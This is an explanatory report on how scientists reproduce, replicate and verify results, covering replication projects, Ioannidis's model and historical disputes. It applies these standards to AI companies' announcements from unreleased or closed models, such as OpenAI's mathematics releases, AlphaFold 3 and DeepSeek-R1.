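# Replication and reproducibility in science, and AI companies' results from unreleased models

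## What counts as checking a scientific result

Scientists most often check one another's published work by two standards, reproducibility and replicability. Both require authors to tell readers enough to redo the work. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). Anyone could read the proofs, but people outside the company could not try the model on a problem themselves.

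AI companies now announce scientific discoveries, security flaws and test scores in much the same way. Some of the usual checks still work on these announcements, but others fail completely.

### Reproducing, replicating and verifying

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*, a 2019 report by the US National Academies, defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data.

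Reproducing a result and replicating it differ in where the data come from. To reproduce a result, a second researcher reruns the original analysis with the same data and code. The National Academies committee expected the numbers to match almost exactly, in many cases down to the last bit. Replicating a result means collecting new data, so chance alone will make the two answers differ a little. Researchers therefore check whether the answers agree within the uncertainty of the measurements, which the committee treated more as a matter of degree than as pass or fail. The committee used a separate term, generalizability, for whether a result holds in other settings or populations.

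Verification means establishing that a result is correct without repeating the process that produced it. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. A reader who follows every step knows that the theorem holds, regardless of who or what wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it.

A drug trial shows how much these checks can differ. Suppose 200 patients take the drug and 200 take a placebo, and the paper reports that 60 patients (30%) recovered on the drug and 45 (22.5%) on the placebo.

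To reproduce this, a statistician gets the patient records and the analysis code from the trial's authors, runs the code again and sees whether the same figures come out. A miscoded patient may turn up at this point, or a group of dropouts whom the analysis left out without saying so. To replicate it, another hospital recruits new patients and gives them the drug, which may take years. To verify the arithmetic, a reader needs only the paper. The reported difference is 7.5 percentage points, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in it) is

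√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.225 × 0.775 / 200) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points. The difference is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance requires. If the paper calls the result significant, the paper is wrong, and the reader has shown it with a calculator.

Each check also has limits. Rerunning the code on fabricated patient data will reproduce the fabricated result. Checking the arithmetic will not reveal that a trial gave the drug to the healthier patients. A new trial can fail because the original result was a fluke or because the second hospital's patients were older. The National Academies committee warned that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean anything went wrong.

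Barba (2018) surveyed how disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" and found that some make no distinction, some follow the National Academies' definitions, and some reverse them. Plesser's *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018) traces the confusion to two traditions. Analytical chemists had long used "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories, with different staff and glassware. In the early 1990s, the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout began using it for running the same software on the same data, a task Claerbout considered so mechanical that "a clerk can do it".

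The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, at first took its definitions from the science of measurement. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it announced that it was swapping its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" to match usage outside computing. People still disagree about the terms. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of replication studies, while *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* criticizes "re-computation" as too narrow a meaning for the word. This report uses the National Academies' definitions from here on.

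### Where the norm came from

The expectation that authors give enough detail for others to check their work is about as old as experimental science. In 1660 Robert Boyle published an account of what happened to candles, small animals and a ticking watch inside a glass vessel as a pump drew out the air. Hardly anyone else owned such a pump, which was expensive and leaked. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer described how Boyle dealt with this by performing experiments in front of witnesses and writing them up at great length, with engravings of the apparatus and reports of failed trials. Readers could then repeat the work or, far more often, picture it well enough to judge it as if they had been present. Shapin and Schaffer called the latter "virtual witnessing".

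Even in the 1660s, there were limits on who could check Boyle's air-pump experiments. By Shapin and Schaffer's account, nobody in that decade built a working pump from the published description alone; people had to see one first. Boyle's critic Thomas Hobbes also complained that the Royal Society, where members watched such experiments, did not admit everyone who might want to watch.

In 1942, the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to state the rules that scientists hold each other to. Two of his four norms bear directly on checking. Under common ownership of findings, a discovery belongs to the whole scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". Under organised scepticism, scientists suspend judgment on a claim until they have examined it against logic and evidence. These were ideals, and scientists have often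 fallen short of them. For a 1974 paper, Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and many of them defended a degree of secrecy as useful to science.

The modern form of the norm, as Plesser put it, is that other scientists "with sufficient skills and means" should be able to follow the published steps and get the same results within experimental error. The mention of means allows for expensive work. Very few groups could afford to build a second particle collider, and physicists do not hold that against the people who built the first. A model could therefore meet the norm even if it is expensive to rebuild, but not if its construction is secret.

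Most obviously, the published detail lets others catch error and fraud. Plesser cites a well-known case from cancer research. The biostatisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes worked out how other teams had predicted which tumours would respond to which drugs. In work from Duke University, they found lists of genes shifted by one row, and cells that resisted a drug labelled as sensitive to it. Doctors were already using such predictions to assign patients to treatments in clinical trials. US investigators later found that one of the Duke researchers had also falsified data. Baggerly and Coombes could find the errors only because enough of the underlying data was public for them to work backwards from it.

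The same detail lets other scientists build on the work, since with the software and data behind a result they can extend it without starting again. It also helps settle credit, because a dated, public account shows who had which idea and when.

A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it is to assign credit for a result when part of the account of how it was produced is missing. OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of the rival company Anthropic, and the two had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster said he had asked OpenAI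 whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He said OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI denied any ties to other research, as Mills reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The proof does not show whether the model used their work, because it would be equally valid either way. The evidence that could settle the question is in training records and logs that OpenAI holds.

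### What an outsider can do with a model

A language model consists of a program and its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets by running training code on a very large dataset. Developers differ in how much of all this they share.

| Kind of model | What an outsider can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased: the developer uses it internally | Read whatever outputs the developer publishes | Running it at all, even for payment |
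| Closed: the public uses it through the company's service | Send it prompts and study the answers | The weights, the training data and any control over when the company changes the model |
| Open-weight: anyone can download the weights | Run a fixed copy, look inside it and modify it | Repeating the training, where the data and code are secret |
| Fully open: the weights, training data and training code are all public | All of the above, and train the model again from scratch | Nothing in principle, though the computing power may cost too much |

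ChatGPT runs on closed models. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, and the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI are fully open.

Reproducibility, as the National Academies define it, requires the same code and the same conditions. An open-weight model is enough for this if the study only uses the model, for example to sort newspaper articles by topic. A study of how training produced the model's abilities requires a fully open model.

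A model can also move from one row of the table to another. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that around the start of August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems from what it called an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. The public can now use GPT-6 Astra, which makes the August results somewhat easier to test. However, a company may keep training a model between an internal experiment and a release, and outsiders cannot compare the two versions.

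### Four claims in one announcement

When a company announces that its new model has proved a theorem, it is usually making four claims: the theorem is true (correctness), the model proved it in the way the company describes (origin), the model can do this sort of work at some rate (ability), and the way the company built the model explains the success (method). Any of the last three can be false even if the theorem is true, and each needs its own evidence.

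Checking whether a result is correct means verifying the result itself. Experts can read a proof, or a computer can check it if somebody has written it in Lean, a programming language in which every logical step is explicit. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof both for human readers and in Lean (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems in the October release. Four days after the release, they pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of its results,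 but readers who have the proof don't have to rely on that. Outside mathematics, readers often have less evidence. If a model predicts that a new compound will kill a bacterium, for example, somebody has to make the compound and test it.

Testing a claim about a result's origin requires records of the prompts, when people sent them, the model's full work log, and any human help. It also matters what the model had seen in training, which Buckmaster was asking about. OpenAI has said, according to Constantin, that nearly all the October papers came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI also disclosed that a human had edited one of the write-ups for readability. Leech and colleagues counted only ten proofs that came with their prompts. An outsider with access to the model could also rerun the same prompt. One failed rerun would prove little, because a language model's output is partly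 random, but a successful one would be strong evidence if the model had not since trained on the published answer.

A few successes reveal very little about a model's ability without the number of attempts, including failures. A model that solves one problem in a hundred will solve about ten if its developer tries a thousand, and those ten proofs will look the same as the work of a model that tried ten problems and solved them all. In August, Willison noted that OpenAI had put the cost of each of its ten solutions at under $2,000 without disclosing how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. In October, the company reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. That is far more informative, though outsiders have to take the 4,000 on trust. A replication, in the National Academies' sense, would mean testing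 the model on new problems chosen by someone other than the company and counting the attempts and successes again.

Method is the hardest of the four to test from outside. If a company credits a result to a new training technique, the direct test is to train two models that differ only in that technique and compare their results. This requires the training data, the code and a lot of computing power. A correct proof can't replace this test, because very different models might have found the same proof. OpenAI's October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes the model only as an "internal frontier model" and gives no explanation of its success that outsiders could test.

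## How replication works in practice and how often it succeeds

To replicate a finding, a second team reads the methods section, obtains the original data, code and materials, often reruns the analysis, repeats the study and judges whether the two results agree. Something is often missing at each step, even when nobody is hiding anything. Several large projects have counted how often this happens, and their figures are a useful baseline for AI companies' announcements because ordinary published science often falls short of the norm too.

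### From the methods section to the laboratory

From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 influential cancer papers and completed 50 of them. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains what stopped the rest.

The papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments in enough detail for the teams to design a repeat without asking the original authors. In the mildest cases, the paper left out catalogue numbers for the chemicals or the density of the cells. In one of the worst, it left out how many cells the researchers had injected into the mice, how they had injected them and on which days they took the measurements. When the teams wrote to the authors, they were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help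 at all or never replied.

The data were even harder to get. To decide how many animals a repeat needs, a team has to know how large the original effect was and how much the measurements varied. These data were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. Even after asking for the rest, the teams had nothing for 68% of experiments, and they sometimes had to estimate the numbers from the heights of bars in a graph. Of the 78 experiments with a reported statistical analysis, only one had any public analysis code, and the original researchers supplied code for ten more.

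Many experiments also depend on materials that nobody sells, such as a particular cell line or a strain of engineered mice. The teams requested these materials for 136 experiments, and the authors were willing to share them for 94.

Having a complete protocol did not ensure that a team could finish the experiment. Although other scientists had reviewed the protocols beforehand, 67% of those that teams started in the laboratory needed changes along the way, and the teams could make only 41% of those changes.

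Some of the gaps had innocent causes. One group sent the project a test that they had left out of their paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

### Rerunning the analysis

In economics and much of social science, other researchers can check many results without a laboratory by running the original code on the original data. The largest recent test was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, which reported its main results in April 2026. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and obtained the original data for 144 of them (24%). They tested 143 papers, including some whose datasets they had rebuilt from public sources. About 54% reproduced precisely, and about 74% reproduced at least approximately,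 which in most cases meant within 15% of the reported figures.

Whether a paper's results could be reproduced depended heavily on what its authors had shared. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 77% of papers reproduced precisely when the team had both data and code, compared with 11% when it had to reconstruct the dataset, for example from census records.

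Some journals require authors to deposit a replication package, which contains the data, the code and instructions for running it. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, studied 110 articles from journals with this rule and reproduced about 85% of the results. They then made reasonable changes to the analysis, such as adding a control variable or dropping outliers, and 72% of the estimates that were originally statistically significant stayed significant and kept the same direction. The sample favoured papers with public data, so 85% may be too high even for these journals.

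The teams in that project spent 13 working days on each paper on average. Language models have made such work much cheaper. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, collected 4,452 replication packages from the five leading general economics journals. A language model tried to rerun each package and compared the output with the published findings. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78% of the total. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.)

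A flagged discrepancy means that the model's rerun and the published article disagree somewhere, so the 78% figure is not the share of economics papers that are wrong. The cause may be a coding error that undermines the main result, but it may also be a typing slip in an appendix table, a newer version of the statistical software, a missing file or the model's misunderstanding of the code. Schwartz and colleagues treat the rerun partly as a check on whether the workflow has understood the original methods, and they write that it "does not aim to evaluate articles". Their work is still in progress, especially on the appendices. The 78% figure is compatible with the 85% that Brodeur and colleagues found, because a single mismatch in a long appendix can be enough for a flag.

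*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes The Economist's account of a smaller exercise, in which the research-checking company Refine ran several AI models on 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. A human reviewer then checked the results for serious errors. The models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

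AI checkers are also getting better at finding errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured the share of errors each model caught in a set of test papers. Early reasoning models caught around 30%, and by July 2026 the best model caught 99%. A checker that catches nearly every error can still raise many false alarms, so someone has to review what it flags, which anyone can do when the replication package is public.

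Rerunning the code shows only that the authors' choices produce the reported numbers. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts per paper reanalysed the data from 100 papers, using whatever methods they thought best. The Center for Open Science reported that 74% of these analyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found nearly the same effect size.

### Collecting new data

Replication in the strict sense requires a new study. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), the project that made the subject famous, repeated 100 psychology studies from three journals, using the original materials where it could get them and samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effects. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies and found in 36% of the replications.

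Two later projects used similar methods in other fields. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reported results from the 50 cancer experiments that the teams managed to complete. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) covered 164 papers from 54 journals as part of SCORE.

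| Field | What the teams repeated | Statistically significant when repeated | Size of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | 36% | About half the original |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive effects with numerical results | 43% | Median 85% smaller |
| Social and behavioural sciences, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | Median correlation 0.10, against 0.25 originally |

A few replications would fail by chance even if every original effect were real and exactly as large as reported. But in the cancer project, about 87% of the replications should then have been statistically significant, roughly twice the share that were. The projects also mostly chose positive findings to repeat. Studies that overestimate an effect by luck are more likely to report a positive finding, so it is normal for replications to find somewhat smaller effects.

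Whether a replication counts as a success also depends on the test. In the cancer project, 79% of the positive effects with numerical results were in the same direction as before. Only 18% of the original effects fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the new data supported), and 3% of the effects were at least as large the second time. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to the papers in their study and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new data, so the original result counted as part of the evidence.

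Teams can also disagree about what counts as the same study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on why the effect was supposed to occur. If the new study doesn't find the effect, the original researchers can reasonably argue that the team chose wrongly.

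For these reasons, the share of original findings that are false may differ from the roughly one half that failed to replicate. Still, a replication rate this low makes a single significant result in these fields much weaker evidence than readers used to assume.

### Why a significant result can easily be false

Ten years before the psychology project reported, Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had set out a simple model that predicts this kind of trouble. The model gives the share of positive findings that are true, known as the positive predictive value or PPV:

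PPV = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

R is the ratio of true to false relationships among all those tested in a field. β is the probability that a study misses a real effect, so 1 − β, the study's power, is the probability that it finds one. α is the probability that a study reports an effect where there is none, by convention usually 0.05.

Suppose R is 0.25, meaning that researchers test one true idea for every four false ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 200 are true and 800 are false. With a power of 0.8, studies will confirm 160 of the true ideas and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, which is 40. Of the 200 positive findings, 160 are true, so the PPV is 0.80. If the studies are small and their power is only 0.2, they will confirm 40 of the true ideas and still produce 40 false positives, for a PPV of 0.50. A reader who sees only the positive findings cannot tell which situation the field is in.

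This is the most favourable case, in which each team tests an idea once and reports the result honestly. Ioannidis added a term for bias, the share of results that would have been negative but that researchers turn positive by dropping patients whose data don't fit, switching outcomes or reporting selectively. If that share is 10%, the PPV in the example falls from 0.80 to about 0.59.

Repeated attempts lower the PPV even more. If ten teams with a power of 0.8 test every idea, and an idea is reported whenever at least one of them gets a positive result, then nearly all of the 200 true ideas will be reported as findings, but so will about 321 of the 800 false ones, which gives a PPV of 0.38. The same is true if one team tries ten times and doesn't report the failures, as long as the attempts are independent. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal for any result that readers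 cannot verify directly.

Replication, by contrast, raises the PPV, and Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed how quickly in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. In the weak field above, with a power of 0.2, an idea has a 50% chance of being true after one positive study. After two independent positive studies, the chance is 80%, because a false idea would need two false positives.

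Critics accepted the general warning but disputed the claim in Ioannidis's title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. In a response with the same title, Goodman and Greenland (2007) argued that the proof was partly circular because the model allowed even very good studies to provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), again under that title, replied that the equations work with any significance threshold and that the estimates for different kinds of study had ranged from 0.1% to 85%. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* takes up another objection, that real effects come in all sizes and do not divide neatly into true and false. Nobody can observe R directly, either. The formula is therefore better at showing what makes findings unreliable than at estimating how many are false.

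### What written instructions leave out

Statistics cannot explain every failed replication. Sometimes the second team lacks a skill that the first team has and never wrote down.

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. In "The TEA Set" (1974), Collins reported that no laboratory in the study had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. For example, the leads to the laser's electrodes had to be short, and some builders got this right only because they copied the layout of a working machine, without knowing that the length mattered. Collins called this tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher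 Michael Polanyi for skills that people have but cannot fully put into words.

Anyone can see whether a laser works, but in *Changing Order* (1985), Collins described a harder case. Around 1969, the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other teams built their own detectors and found nothing. Their failure counted against Weber only if their detectors were good, and the obvious test of a good detector was whether it picked up gravitational waves when they were there. But the physicists disagreed about whether they were there. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress, and argued that scientists get out of it through persuasion and reputation as well as evidence.

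The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that the physicists had good ways to resolve this problem. They could calibrate a detector by feeding in artificial pulses of known energy and checking whether it registered them. Weber's critics did this, and their detectors picked up the pulses well. Some also analysed their data by Weber's own method and still found no waves. They also found plain mistakes in Weber's work. He had reported simultaneous signals in two distant detectors, but he had misread the time zone on one set of recordings, so the signals were actually about four hours apart.

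Collins had already objected that calibration assumes an artificial pulse behaves like a real wave. That is true, but finding the time-zone mistake didn't require that assumption. Franklin's reply seems right for this case, though settling the dispute took critics who had their own detectors and could look at the recordings behind Weber's claims.

### Exceptions for companies

Companies have sometimes taken part in science without giving others this kind of access. Around 2011 and 2012, the drug companies Bayer and Amgen caused alarm when they reported that they could confirm only 25% and 11%, respectively, of the promising studies they had tried to repeat. Errington and colleagues note that, for proprietary reasons, the companies released very little about which studies had failed or how they had repeated them. Outsiders therefore could not check the replications.

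The best-known dispute was over the human genome. In February 2001, the company Celera Genomics published its version of the genome in the journal Science, while a publicly funded consortium published another in Nature. Geneticists expected authors to deposit DNA sequences in GenBank, a public database whose contents anyone could download and reuse. Science let Celera keep its sequence on the company's own website instead. Academic researchers who agreed not to pass the data on could download up to a million letters of DNA a week, a rate at which the whole genome would take over 50 years. To download more, they needed a signed agreement from their institution. Researchers at other companies faced stricter terms.

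Many geneticists protested. The journal Science defended the arrangement, saying that it still let readers check the paper's conclusions and that the data might otherwise have stayed secret. The journal made a similar exception the following year for the Swiss company Syngenta's draft of the rice genome.

Readers also disputed what Celera's paper had shown about its method. Celera had broken the genome into tiny pieces, read them and used computers to reassemble them. Many geneticists had doubted that this would work on such a large genome. But Celera had also used data from the public consortium, and in 2002 three of the consortium's leaders, Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, argued that the paper was therefore not an independent test of the method. Celera's scientists disagreed. The sequence could be largely correct whichever side was right. Celera released its data to the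 public in 2005.

The US National Research Council responded to the wider dispute with *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials* (2003). Its committee saw publication as an exchange in which authors receive credit for disclosing their work. The committee said authors should provide whatever supports a paper's main claims and would allow a skilled person to verify or replicate them. If a dataset is too large to print, they should make it freely available in another way, using a public repository if their field has one. The committee applied the same rules to scientists in universities, government and industry. This implies that a company may keep its data secret but shouldn't then expect the credit of a scientific paper.

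Journals did not follow this answer consistently, and in 2024 Nature published Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 without its code.

### What journals require now

The most widely used standard for journals is the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, which the Center for Open Science maintains. The latest version, set out in *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026), covers seven things that authors can make public: the study's registration, protocol, analysis plan, completed reporting checklist, materials, data and code. A journal can choose one of three levels for each.

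At the lowest level, Disclosed, authors only have to state whether the item is available, so "the data are not available" is enough to comply. At the next level, Shared and Cited, they have to make the item public and cite it, and data and code must go into a trusted repository. At the highest level, Certified, someone independent of the authors confirms that they have shared and cited the item properly. The guidelines also encourage journals to have an independent party rerun the analysis before publication, and to check the final paper against the original plan for results that the authors left out.

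More than 5,000 journals and organisations signed the 2015 version of the guidelines, but signing committed them only to reviewing their own policies against it. Grant and colleagues describe the new version as a shared framework "rather than a universal mandate". Under the guidelines, journals can set different levels for different kinds of study and should allow exceptions, for example on ethical grounds.

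Enforcement of sharing policies varies just as much. In 2011, Science began requiring authors to make their data and code available to readers as a condition of publication. In 2018, Victoria Stodden and two colleagues reported a test of the policy on 204 of the journal's papers. They could get the materials for 44% and reproduce the findings of 26%. Many authors did not share their materials when asked.

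Sharing rules work much better when the journal checks the files itself. Brodeur and colleagues found that the share of papers with a replication package at 12 economics and political science journals rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% by 2021. Most of these journals now have a data editor, whose job includes running the authors' code before publication. At journals that appointed one during this period, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) used an AI-assisted workflow to rerun 92 published studies. The workflow succeeded with 87% of them and failed with the rest because their materials were incomplete.

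These journals can enforce their requirements because authors need the publication. A company that announces a discovery on its own website doesn't have to meet a data editor's requirements.

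## What AI companies publish about their models and what they withhold

AI companies largely decide for themselves what to publish about their models. The leading companies usually publish a long report with each major release. Most of the report covers what the model can do and how safely it behaves, with very little on how the company built it.

### What a full description would contain

The most detailed checklist comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. The table lists the items that matter most to someone who wants to rebuild a model or repeat its tests.

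| Item | What a full description gives | Companies that gave it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The detailed design of the network, including its size | 5 |
| Training data | Sources, amount, languages, subjects and filtering | 5 gave the amount |
| Training method | Each stage of training and its objective | About half |
| Training code | Code that lets others train and run the model | 1 (IBM) |
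| Computing power | The amount used in the final training run | 2 (IBM and Writer) |
| Evaluation code | The code and prompts behind the published capability scores | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Overlap with tests | How many test questions also appear in the training data | 0 |
| Weights | A copy that anyone can download | 5 |

Some of these items also let a reader check the others. Training a standard language model takes roughly

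C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Each weight needs about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust it. In its 2024 report on Llama 3.1, Meta gave 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest version. Multiplying these by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is the figure that Meta reported. If Meta had published only one of the three numbers, readers would have had nothing to compare it with. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), Meta also publishes the type of chip and the hours of chip time for each Llama release, which allow a second estimate.

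Reports on closed models rarely allow this kind of check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September and is about 210 pages long. Its section on training data and process takes up about half a page. Anthropic writes that it used "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It removed duplicates, filtered the text and respected websites' requests not to be crawled. It then trained the model further to act as an assistant with the values in a document called Claude's constitution.

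Those paragraphs do not name any datasets or give the proportions of the mix. They also leave out the architecture, the parameter count (the number of weights) and the computing power. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the previous version from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

Nearly all of the card is about tests, with about 40 pages on capabilities and almost 50 on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself but also brought in outside testers. Some of the detail would help another researcher repeat the tests. For example, an appendix includes the blocklist Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The card gives a lot of evidence about the model's ability but almost none about which part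 of the training produced it.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI used to publish much more about its models than it does now. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. The accompanying paper described the architecture and explained how the company had collected its training text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. But OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the dataset and training code. It released the larger versions in stages, ending in November with the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

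OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described roughly how the company built the model, giving its size (175 billion weights), the proportions of its training data and the computing power used. OpenAI kept the weights and sold access to the model, so readers could not run their own copy.

OpenAI withheld both the weights and a detailed description of GPT-4 when it announced the model in March 2023. Its technical report said that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard design for language models, and that OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback. The report gave no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share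 its research so openly.

The same report had dozens of pages on the model's exam results, weaknesses and risks. A 2024 study by Xu and Mustafaraj, cited in *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), found that across its GPT reports, OpenAI had become clearer about its models' limitations and uses but less open about how they were developed.

### Two disputes over papers in Nature

Google's scientists have twice published a major result in Nature without the code, and other scientists protested both times.

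In January 2020 McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported testing an AI system that looked for breast cancer in mammograms. They used scans from about 26,000 women in Britain and 3,000 in the United States, and compared the system's results with the decisions radiologists had originally made. In the American data, the system's false alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists' and its rate of missed cancers 9.4 points lower. The British improvements were smaller, at 1.2 and 2.7 points. The paper did not include the training code, which the team said depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to release.

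That October, Nature published a reply by Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a computational biologist in Toronto, and about twenty colleagues, including Ioannidis. They listed settings that the paper had left out, such as how quickly the networks adjusted their weights during training. Without these settings, another team could not rebuild the system, even if it had its own mammograms. They argued that the missing methods and code undermined the paper's scientific value. They accepted that patients' scans might have to stay private, but pointed out that Google could still share the code.

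McKinney and colleagues responded by publishing more of the settings. They still declined to release the code, arguing that most of what remained would be of little use to outsiders, that the law on liability for medical AI was unsettled, and that companies need to be able to earn money from such technology. None of these points helps a reader who wants to know if the system works. The trained model would have been more useful for that than the code, since a hospital could have tried it on its own scans without seeing any of Google's data.

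The protest over AlphaFold 3 achieved more. The model, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA and some drugs. Nature published the paper in May 2024 with a written outline of the algorithm instead of the code. Scientists could use the model through a website, but at first they were limited to ten predictions a day. They also had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test the model on a new drug candidate. DeepMind said it had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's drug-discovery business.

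More than 1,000 people signed an open letter to Nature objecting that readers could not properly test or build on the work. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper and said he never got the code despite repeated requests. Nature's editors defended the exception in an editorial, noting that private companies do much of the world's research and may not publish it if journals insist on full disclosure. They also mentioned possible misuse of the model.

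DeepMind had promised to release the code for AlphaFold 3 within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for running the model, but only academics could apply for the weights, and only for non-commercial use. DeepMind did not release the training code. Several groups had already started building their own copies of the model.

### A language model goes through peer review

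In September 2025, Nature published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 was the first major language model to go through peer review. Eight reviewers examined the paper, and the journal published their comments along with the company's answers. DeepSeek had released the weights that January, so the reviewers and others could run the model.

The paper explained the central training technique in enough detail for other programmers to write their own version. For each practice question, the model produced a group of 16 answers, and an automatic checker scored each one, mainly on whether the final answer was correct. The training then compared each answer's score, r, with the rest of its group:

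advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones, and nobody has to give it worked solutions.

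DeepSeek also reported that the reasoning training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million to train the base model.

DeepSeek did not publish R1's full training data or training code. When a reviewer asked about reports that R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, DeepSeek replied that it had not copied them deliberately, but that the web pages used to train the base model contained text written by AI. The reviewers could not check this against the data. The paper was therefore good evidence about the training method, but readers had to rely on DeepSeek's account for part of the model's origin.

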